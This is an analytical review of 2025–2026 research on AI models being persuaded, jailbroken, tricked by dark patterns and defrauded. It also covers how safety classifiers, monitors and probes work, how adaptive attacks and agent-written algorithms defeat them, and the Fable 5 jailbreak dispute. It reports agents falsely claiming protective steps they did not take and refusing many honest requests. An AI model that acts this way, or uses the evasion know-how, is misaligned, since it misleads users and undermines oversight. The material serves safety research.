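The same words can influence people and models for different reasons. The foot-in-the-door effect is weak on average in people, but GPT-4o mini complied with the lidocaine request every time after giving one earlier answer. A model could do this without any wish to be consistent, by continuing the pattern in its input, as in many-shot jailbreaking. Answering one of Jordan's harmless questions made every model less likely to comply with the next request, which supports this reading. Earlier cooperation is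 evidently not enough, and the earlier answer may need to be of the same kind as the one the attacker wants.

The sister and the stranger provide the strongest evidence for imitation, since changing a few words hardly makes a request less familiar. The scam scenarios also give it some support, because there was no refusal to avoid. In both cases, though, the added text may have worked by giving the models information about the risk. The wide range of the control prompts in 2025 favours the unfamiliar-wording account. So does the failure of persuasion on the early Claude models, which were presumably trained on much the same kind of text as their competitors but had different safety training. Jordan's results are hard to explain by simple imitation, because models trained on similar text should not respond in opposite directions to the same human technique. Later training must at least be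 able to reverse the effect.

To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to control the refusal training. They could take an open model without such training and teach copies of it to refuse some harmless type of question, as Nikolić and colleagues did with mathematics. One copy would learn to refuse only blunt questions. A second would also learn to refuse questions accompanied by an expert's endorsement, and a third would learn to refuse questions accompanied by irrelevant text of the same length. The researchers would then test every copy with expert endorsements, endorsements from people with no expertise, and irrelevant text.

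If unfamiliar wording is the cause, all three additions should work about equally well on the copy trained on blunt questions, and the other copies should resist whatever their training covered. If imitation is the cause, the expert's endorsement should work better than the other two additions on the first copy, and should also make the original model, which never learned to refuse, more likely to comply. A stricter test would be to train small models from scratch on text in which people usually turn experts down. If imitation is the cause, an expert's endorsement should make those models less likely to comply.

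## 2025 to 2026: AI agents and people facing the same deceptions

Experiments on persuading models mostly use different requests from experiments on people, so their results can't show whether models or people are easier to deceive. Web pages allow a more direct comparison, because an agent that shops or books online uses pages designed for people. Many of these pages contain dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices against their own interests, such as a pre-ticked box for an expensive extra. From September 2025, three research teams published tests in which agents and human volunteers faced the same dark patterns.

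### Seven hundred tasks with a trap in each

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on archived copies of real ones. Each task had a goal, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, and a trap that the user could avoid while still reaching the goal. The generated tasks also had clean versions without the trap. Agents completed about 99% or more of these, so their failures on the other versions came from the traps.

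The researchers recruited 200 people online and gave them the same instructions and pages as the agents, without mentioning dark patterns. The dark patterns worked in 31.0% of human runs on the generated sites and 33.4% on the real ones. For the six agents, the rates were 59.6% to 78.5% on the generated sites and 55.0% to 71.4% on the real ones. The paper's summary gives the agents' rate as over 70%, but only four of the six exceeded 70% on the generated sites and only one did on the real sites.

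The table shows how often each kind of trap worked on the generated sites.

| Type of trap | Example | People | Six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | An extra item appears in the basket | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |
| Urgency | A countdown timer | 22.7% | 50.0–87.5% |
| Misdirection | A question with a double negative | 23.3% | 47.4–65.6% |
| Social proof | Dubious reviews or "people viewing this item" | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |
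| Obstruction | A pop-up that hides a price comparison | 44.0% | 85.7–100.0% |
| Forced action | An account that seems compulsory | 33.8% | 45.5–72.2% |

Social proof produced one of the widest gaps between agents and people. People fell for sneaking more often than for any other deception, and one agent, which used OpenAI's o3, fell for it slightly less often than they did.

People also recovered better, reaching the goal in 81% of the generated tasks, compared with 20 to 37% for the agents. People triggered the trap in 31% of runs, so in at least 12% they must have done both, for example by buying the right item along with an unwanted extra.

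### Do more capable agents fall for more traps?

Cuvin and colleagues also tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, an open model that can read screenshots, and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash different limits on how long it could reason. They concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. The last column of the table is calculated from their results by subtracting the first two percentages from 100. It shows the smallest possible share of runs in which the agent neither reached the goal nor triggered the trap.

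| Model | Goal reached | Trap worked | Neither, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 11.7% | 43.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 11.5% | 58.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 23.2% | 72.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 38.6% | 73.7% | 0% |
| Gemini, up to 256 reasoning tokens | 16.4% | 38.5% | 45.1% |
| Gemini, up to 2,048 | 38.5% | 57.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini, up to 16,384 | 26.9% | 71.2% | 1.9% |

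The smallest Qwen model and the briefest Gemini setting failed the task without triggering the trap in more than four runs out of ten. Many of those runs may have ended before the agent reached the trap, so the low rates at which these agents triggered it don't show that they recognised it.

This can't explain the last step for Gemini, where more reasoning made the agent both less successful and easier to trap. In one task, the agent had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to buy a particular model before it sold out. With the shortest reasoning limit, the agent dismissed the pop-up as ordinary marketing and chose a different fryer. With the longest, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a possible sign of quality and bought the promoted model. Longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect. For o3, the trap rate was 67.2% at the lowest reasoning setting and 70.2% at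 the highest. GPT-5 also had a somewhat lower trap rate than the older GPT-4o on the generated sites (70.8% versus 78.5%).

In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) built TrickyArena, a set of four imitation websites (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) with 14 dark patterns that can be switched on or off. With one pattern switched on, six agents running on GPT-4o fell for it 41% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern, which was also among the best at completing tasks.

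The researchers recorded for each run whether the agent finished the task and whether it fell for the trap. All six agents finished the task and avoided the trap in a similar share of runs, between 13% and 22%. Agent-E and the other agent with a low trap rate neither finished the task nor fell for the trap in about two thirds of their runs. Recordings of a sample of these failures showed some agents going in loops and others giving up before they reached the trap. An agent's trap rate is therefore hard to interpret without its success rate, since an agent may avoid a trap only because it never reached it.

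### Warnings and a second model

Cuvin and colleagues tried two defences on four of their agents. One added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agent's instructions, along with a warning to avoid them, and reduced the average trap rate from 74.7% to 62.7%. The other used a second language model to inspect each page and flag the element to avoid, and reduced the rate to 46.1%. Even with these defences, the agents fell for traps more often than people who had no warning.

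Both defences worked best against urgency and social proof, which are easy to see on the page. They helped less when avoiding the trap took several steps. The second model correctly identified a trap at some point in only 63 to 73% of tasks, depending on the model. Detecting a trap didn't always help. One agent described a "hot deal" pop-up as a pressured sales tactic, then reasoned that the product matched its instructions and added it to the basket.

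In Ersoy and colleagues' tests, the most effective warnings gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding one particular trap. With these warnings, agents fell for traps only about 32% less often on average, and a user could write the instructions only after seeing the trap.

### A study that found no gap

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that agents and people fell for dark patterns about equally often. A browser extension inserted the patterns into 55 live consumer websites as the pages loaded, and 313 tasks led users through them. Twenty-nine people each did 10 to 20 of the tasks on a university campus, and fell for 32.5% of the dark patterns they responded to. Five agents fell for between 31.7% and 37.6%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

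The human rate is almost the same as in *DECEPTICON*, but the agent rates differ, even though the two studies tested some of the same models. GPT-5 fell for 70.8% of the traps on *DECEPTICON*'s generated sites but only 31.7% in *SusBench*.

Part of the reason may be how the traps related to the task. In a typical *SusBench* example of social proof, the page said that a free trial was popular, but the task didn't call for a trial and the page offered a "No, thanks" button. Agents fell for this type only 6 to 7% of the time. In *DECEPTICON*, reviews and popularity notices could be relevant to which product to buy, a choice the user had often left to the agent. An agent looking for the best air fryer has some reason to consider them. The software connecting the model to the browser also differed. *SusBench* ran GPT-5 through the widely used program Browser Use. The one *DECEPTICON* agent that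 used this program had the lowest trap rate, although it also ran on a different model.

In *SusBench*, people and agents fell for the same types of trap. People missed hidden information, such as a fee shown only after a click, 82% of the time, and agents missed it 85 to 92% of the time. Pre-selected options deceived 56% of people and 63 to 87% of agents. Both groups usually resisted messages that tried to shame them into accepting an offer. Several participants said they dismissed pop-ups by reflex, a habit that helps against pushy advertisements but not against pre-ticked boxes.

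How an agent read the page also affected its mistakes. Two of the five agents worked only from screenshots, and they fell for about a third of the pop-up advertisements, often because the close button was faint. Browser Use also reads the page's code and marks each button with a box, which made the faint ones easy to find. But when an advertisement imitated a real button, the box sometimes left out the small "Advertisement" label above it. With Gemini or Claude, Browser Use fell for more than half of these disguised advertisements, compared with 16% for the agents that saw only the screenshot.

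With only 29 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Guo and colleagues also left out runs with no response to the trap, which made up about 4% of human runs and 6 to 13% of agent runs. Counting all the excluded agent runs as failures would raise the agents' failure rates, but they would still be far below those in *DECEPTICON*.

### When a person watches the agent

Some companies ask users to supervise their agents and approve important steps. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested whether this supervision helps. They built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and first ran six agents on them. Some agents noticed a dark pattern but did nothing about it. Two noted that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked and concluded that they didn't need to change it.

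The researchers then chose the most careful agent, OpenAI's Operator, for a study with 22 people. Each person did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. To simulate supervision, participants watched a recording of the agent. They could pause it, show approval by letting it continue, or show disagreement by skipping the rest.

People working alone avoided the trap 72% of the time, averaged over the 16 tasks, which is close to the human results in the other two studies. People supervising Operator avoided it 85% of the time. The text of the paper reports an improvement on 14 tasks, but its table shows that ten tasks improved, four stayed the same and two got worse. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the results for single tasks are rough.

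Most of the remaining failures occurred where the agent had asked for help. In the first part of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 traps and stopped to ask the user about the other five. When people supervised those five tasks, they avoided the trap only 54% of the time on average, so Operator was often handing the decision to someone no better prepared to make it.

Tang and colleagues suggest this is because participants followed the agent's choices on a split screen and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and 13 said they had to guess why it had done something. Participants reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone. Some avoided traps without recognising them, by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through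 them. Stopping the agent was safe but left the task unfinished.

### What a fair comparison needs

TrickyArena had no human participants, and the reviewers who accepted the study for a major security conference objected to this, noting that the agents' weakness would be less worrying if the same pages fooled people about as often. Ersoy and colleagues agreed that a human baseline would help, but said they couldn't take one from earlier research because those experiments used different traps, pages and tasks. They said a proper baseline would need participants who represent the population and a design that doesn't make them unusually suspicious.

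In a fair test, people and agents face the same trap on the same page, with the same goal. Otherwise a difference between 41% and 31% may only mean that one team built better traps. The page also needs a clean version, without the trap, to separate failures caused by deception from ordinary incompetence. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) does this for misleading graphs by giving each task two versions with the same steps, available actions and scoring, but different charts. *DECEPTICON* meets both conditions on its generated sites, where people completed every clean task.

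The stakes should be the same too, and they weren't in any of the three studies with human participants. The participants weren't spending their own money, and Tang and colleagues gave theirs fictional personal details to enter. Someone paid by the hour to buy an imaginary headset may check the basket less carefully than a real customer would, in which case the human rates are too high. But people may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

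Participants also shouldn't expect a trick. Guo and colleagues described their study as simulated online shopping and asked people afterwards whether they had noticed anything odd. Twenty-five of the 29 thought the dark patterns were part of the websites. But the participants were aged 18 to 37, mostly well educated, and shopped online at least once a week. Earlier research that Guo and colleagues cite found that older and less educated people were more susceptible to some dark patterns, so a more representative group might have done worse than the agents.

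### Talking an agent out of money

Unlike dark patterns, which are fixed parts of a page, a fraudster can respond to what the victim says. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can resist this kind of fraud. The agent manages a fictional user's messages, payments, passwords and other accounts in more than 30 simulated apps. GPT-5.4 plays an attacker who writes to the agent while posing as someone the user trusts. The attack succeeds if the agent sends money without authorisation or gives away sensitive information.

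The 320 tasks are half in Chinese and half in English, at four levels of difficulty. At the first two levels, the attacker knows little about the user, and the agent can check the story, for example by calling a relative who will deny it. At the third, the attacker has details such as medical records or past payments, and the agent cannot check the story. At the fourth, accomplices answer the agent's enquiries and confirm the lie, much as the customers in a fake betting shop once did.

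The table shows results for six of the 11 models on the Chinese tasks. The last column gives the success rate when the attacker also used prompt injection, adding instructions for the agent to ignore its rules.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Average loss per task | With prompt injection added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | ¥67 | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | ¥53 | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | ¥142 | 15.6% |
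| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | ¥1,207 | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | ¥1,737 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | ¥3,536 | 86.2% |

The largest loss in a single conversation was more than 40,000 yuan (over $5,000) of simulated money. Attackers often began with a small request, such as a 50-yuan registration fee, then asked for larger amounts, up to thousands. The agents tended to judge each payment separately and didn't notice the growing total. Claude Opus 4.6 became more resistant when the attacker added prompt injection, probably because the crude instructions revealed the fraud. Results also depended on the language. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 43.1% of the time in English, more than twice the rate in Chinese. GPT-6 was tested only in Chinese.

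A low success rate doesn't always mean an agent can recognise fraud. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 refused 45% of honest requests from real contacts. Some agents also reported protective steps they hadn't taken, such as calling the police. On average, the 11 models checked only about 15% of the suspicious claims they could have checked.

Success rates rose sharply at the third level, and He and colleagues conclude that being able to verify a story is the main defence. But the attacker also knows much more about the user at that level, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. The attacker's knowledge may have mattered more, since the agents rarely checked anything.

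He and colleagues also compared their own attack plans with plans written by three language models. On Qwen3-8B, the human-written plans succeeded 84.3% of the time and the best set of machine-written ones 31.3%. The machine-written plans included requests for implausible sums without building up to them, and relied on made-up facts about the user. GPT-5.4 played the attacker throughout the benchmark, so the results don't show that people are better at conducting the fraud. Preparation was also unequal, because the human designers spent about an hour on each plan, drew on real cases and consulted anti-fraud specialists, while the models received only a subject area and a difficulty level. In the 2024 phishing trial, models that could research their targets matched the human experts.

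The benchmark had no human victims, so it can't show whether a person would have lost less. A human comparison would be hard to set up, because participants would have to care about the money as if it were their own and believe the caller might be a relative.

### Newer models and real shops

The three studies with human participants tested only models from 2025 or earlier. *DECEPTICON* and *SusBench* used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, among others, and Tang and colleagues tested some older models. Newer models had replaced these by late 2026, so the measured gaps apply to an earlier generation of agents.

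More recent tests show large differences between models but don't include people. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports 6,156 Christmas shopping runs by nine models. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time overall, but Claude Opus never did. Together with GPT-6's results on the fraud benchmark, this suggests that susceptibility isn't inevitable in language models. Without human shoppers, though, we can't tell whether people would have bought the fake deal less often.

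Deployed systems have also caused or suffered losses. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran a shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Journalists talked it into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. In November 2026, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported that AI tools were steering shoppers to online shops that scammers had created with AI. In those cases the scammer first deceives the software, and customers then lose money by trusting its recommendation.

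## 2025 to 2026: defences, the cost of breaking them, and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

By 2026, the leading developers of language models no longer relied on refusal training alone. They had added other safeguards, so an attack that got past one might still fail at the next. Outside testers have tried to estimate what it costs to break these systems. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Anthropic's newest models three days after their release.

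### Layers around the model

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's account of that dispute, calls the company's approach "defense in depth". No single safeguard is reliable, but an attacker has to defeat several at once. The innermost layer is refusal training, which changes the model itself. Safety classifiers surround it and check both the user's requests and the model's answers.

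Some developers also check the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, would choose this kind of monitoring if he could have only one layer of defence. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview, he says that the harmful goal tends to keep appearing in a jailbroken model's reasoning, where a monitor can detect it. Developers can also use a probe, a classifier that needs little compute and reads the model's activations instead of its text. Gleave warns that adding probes can make the layers less independent, because several defences then rely on the same activations.

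Suppose two classifiers each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. If they always miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. Attackers look for prompts that every classifier misses, so multiplying the separate miss rates usually underestimates how many attacks get through.

Other safeguards apply after the conversation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to find and study jailbreaks. Companies can also ban accounts, though Gleave considers bans weak for now. Anthropic blocks accounts based in China, but Gleave says everyone he knows there has an account, because resellers make bans cheap to get around. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each new account more expensive without requiring proof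 of identity.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A classifier typically scores each request or answer for how harmful it looks, and the operator chooses the threshold score at which to block it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Because harmless requests are far more common, even a small false alarm rate affects many people. The table uses invented numbers for a service that receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful.

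| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | about 1,000 (0.1%) | about 7% |
| Low | 5 | about 20,000 (2%) | about 0.5% |

The lower threshold stops 15 more harmful requests but also blocks about 19,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 1,300 for each extra harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one successful attack could do.

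Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later document on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The classifiers should block all "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and all "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which professional security testers also need. They block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", such as looking for flaws that other models could also find. They should allow "benign" work such as debugging, but sometimes block it by mistake.

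A wide margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. A trick that makes requests look slightly safer than they are may get one from the margin past the classifier, but a plainly harmful request must be made to look much safer. Anthropic describes a jailbreak that reaches only the margin as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, is more serious, and a universal one is the most serious.

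The margin leads to refusals that users find unreasonable. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to an older model. He thinks wide margins can work in biology but not in cybersecurity, because malicious low-level software resembles ordinary system software and coding agents bring in most of the revenue. Anthropic used a wide margin for cybersecurity anyway, and says it expected the false alarms to frustrate people.

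### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known classifiers of this kind come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model wrote them. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

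People also spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak, defined in this test as a single technique that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a more usable version. Four of the 339 participants completed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

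Anthropic published a new version in January 2026. It examines each answer alongside the conversation that led to it, and runs a check that takes little compute on all traffic to decide which exchanges need a more intensive one. Anthropic reported that this version refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, although they found narrower ones.

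These are the company's own results, and later outside work challenged them. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a stronger automated attack that needs access only to a model's responses. CNAS reports that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak covered too few kinds of request to count as universal.

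In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, a researcher from the institute says the team has jailbroken every model it has tried. The researcher sees real progress, but attributes it to developers' effort and investment and sees little sign that models become more robust just by becoming smarter.

### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed set of known jailbreaks. A developer can do well on such a test by blocking those particular attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change approach. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

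The team used both automated searches and an online competition with more than 500 participants. The participants succeeded in every scenario they attempted, including those where a fixed set of attacks had never worked. Nasr and colleagues note a similar history with image classifiers, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Programs that needed little computation were better than people at attacking image classifiers, but expert people still routinely outperform programs against language models.

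Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not what it would cost. They also tested each defence separately, while a commercial service combines several and can ban suspicious accounts. Because the tests differed between defences, the rates can't be used to rank them.

AI agents can now do some of the work of inventing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 existing methods in the tradition of GCG, the 2023 token search. With almost no human involvement, the agent proposed a new search algorithm, coded it, tested it within a fixed computing budget and used the result to plan its next attempt. For comparison, the researchers used a standard optimisation tool to tune the settings of 25 existing methods.

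The agent's sixth algorithm beat the best result from the tuned methods. After 82 attempts, the agent had reached a tenth of that result's loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the desired text. The researchers had the agent develop these algorithms on three small open models, with random strings of tokens as the desired text, then tested them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithm made the model print a harmless word chosen by the attacker in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. Agent-written algorithms also beat existing ones against an open safety classifier from OpenAI.

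Most of the progress came from recombining parts of earlier attacks and adjusting their settings. When the agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection of attacks. This makes it more like a fast, persistent engineer than an inventor of new principles. An attacker without the target's weights would have to rely on transfer, which Gleave says has become less reliable for this type of attack as companies' training methods have diverged. Developers have their own models' weights, and *Claudini* argues that they should have to test any new defence against this kind of agent.

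### Filters weaker than their models

A classifier that checks every message has to use little computing power, so, like the small draft models used for screening, it may miss a message that only the larger model can process. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production* (2025) reports that an attack exploiting this difference worked on chat services from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral.

A better filter may not remove the problem entirely. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on assumptions from cryptography, where it is also easy to construct messages that nobody can read without the right key or enough time. It shows that such models and prompts exist, but not how often an attacker could find such prompts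 for a given commercial system.

The result about prompts also doesn't rule out defences at other points. A classifier can check the answer without understanding the request, and a company can run a more powerful classifier on suspicious exchanges. Ball and colleagues show that checking answers can be intractable too, but only in particular settings. Gleave, who worked on adversarial attacks for a decade, long believed that attackers would keep the advantage. He now thinks defenders can have it when an attacker wants detailed harmful help over several turns, because the model has to understand the harmful aim and keep assisting for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it. An attack on an image classifier, by contrast, only has to cause one mistake. He is more pessimistic about requests that are equally useful to attackers and defenders, since even a perfect understanding of the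 text may not reveal the user's intent.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared the safeguards of four leading commercial models in July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. Gleave, one of the researchers, says many of the most effective building blocks, such as appeals to authority, resemble ways of persuading a credulous person.

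The harmful requests covered five domains of threat, which were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight requests in each domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tested it on the domain's full set of 72. They called it a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one or more domains.

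| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to either model. Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as its predecessor, Grok 4.3, in every domain except biology.

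The $58 figure is the cost of the random tests on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100 and stops at the first that passes. This attacker would pay between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skipping the eight-request check would raise the cost to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. For cyber threats, the choice of method changes Grok's cost from $24, the figure in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), to $206 for the attacker who starts with eight requests. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under all the assumptions the researchers used.

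The figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower limit, calculated from tests that found no universal jailbreak. If a share *p* of all combinations worked, the chance of *n* random tries all failing would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after 1,000 failures we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of combinations work. An attacker choosing at random from the same combinations would need at least 333 tries on average, and multiplying that by the cost of each try gives the minimum cost. Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 limit in biology, where the tests found no universal jailbreak for them either. The limit therefore depends on how much testing the researchers did, and it can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break.

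The judge, a set of three automated checks, also affected the results. It tested whether an answer complied with the request, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful content. Compared with human readers on 600 answers, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% and barely qualify. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of real successes, the same jailbreak would score about 67% and not qualify. Gleave attributes the good biology results to developers having started there and to a clearer line between harmful and legitimate questions, but the judge's misses may also explain part of them. They probably don't explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, because human readers found no successful attacks among 200 randomly chosen answers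 from two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to a model's answers. They didn't test the models as agents or check whether the harmful answers were correct, and their prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They present the test as a minimum standard, so passing it doesn't prove that a model is secure. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 in its test around the start of July, although the UK AI Security Institute had found one in April by other means. OpenAI may have blocked that jailbreak before FAR.AI's test.

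GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result soon needed the same qualification. On 3 August, three weeks after FAR.AI's tests, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that a universal jailbreak had made the model assist with cyberattacks. They don't describe the technique or give a success rate, so it is impossible to tell how it would have scored on the leaderboard. The figure of more than $14,000 is the cost of one search method, and another attacker may have found a cheaper one.

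### Three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and had the wide safety margin.

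Within days, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. CNAS says that researchers at several other companies had also reported jailbreaks.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

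Anthropic objected the same day. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen under a transparent process set out in law.

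The government's reasons are known mostly from reports. The administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS writes that the government issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. A restriction based on nationality also fit the risk poorly, because an American could have used the same jailbreak.

The dispute took more than two weeks to resolve. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that on the same day, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze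 and approve" it. He reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity and collaborate on future releases.

By then, Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other models. It reported that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers very little they couldn't already get. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it is also the source of the claim that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

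Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The company admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot judge whether the change was worthwhile, especially if Anthropic is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. The 99% figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how the classifier would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

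### Grading a jailbreak

Part of the disagreement was about what made a jailbreak serious enough to withdraw a model. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale adds up scores on four axes:

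- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill in using language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, assessors may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

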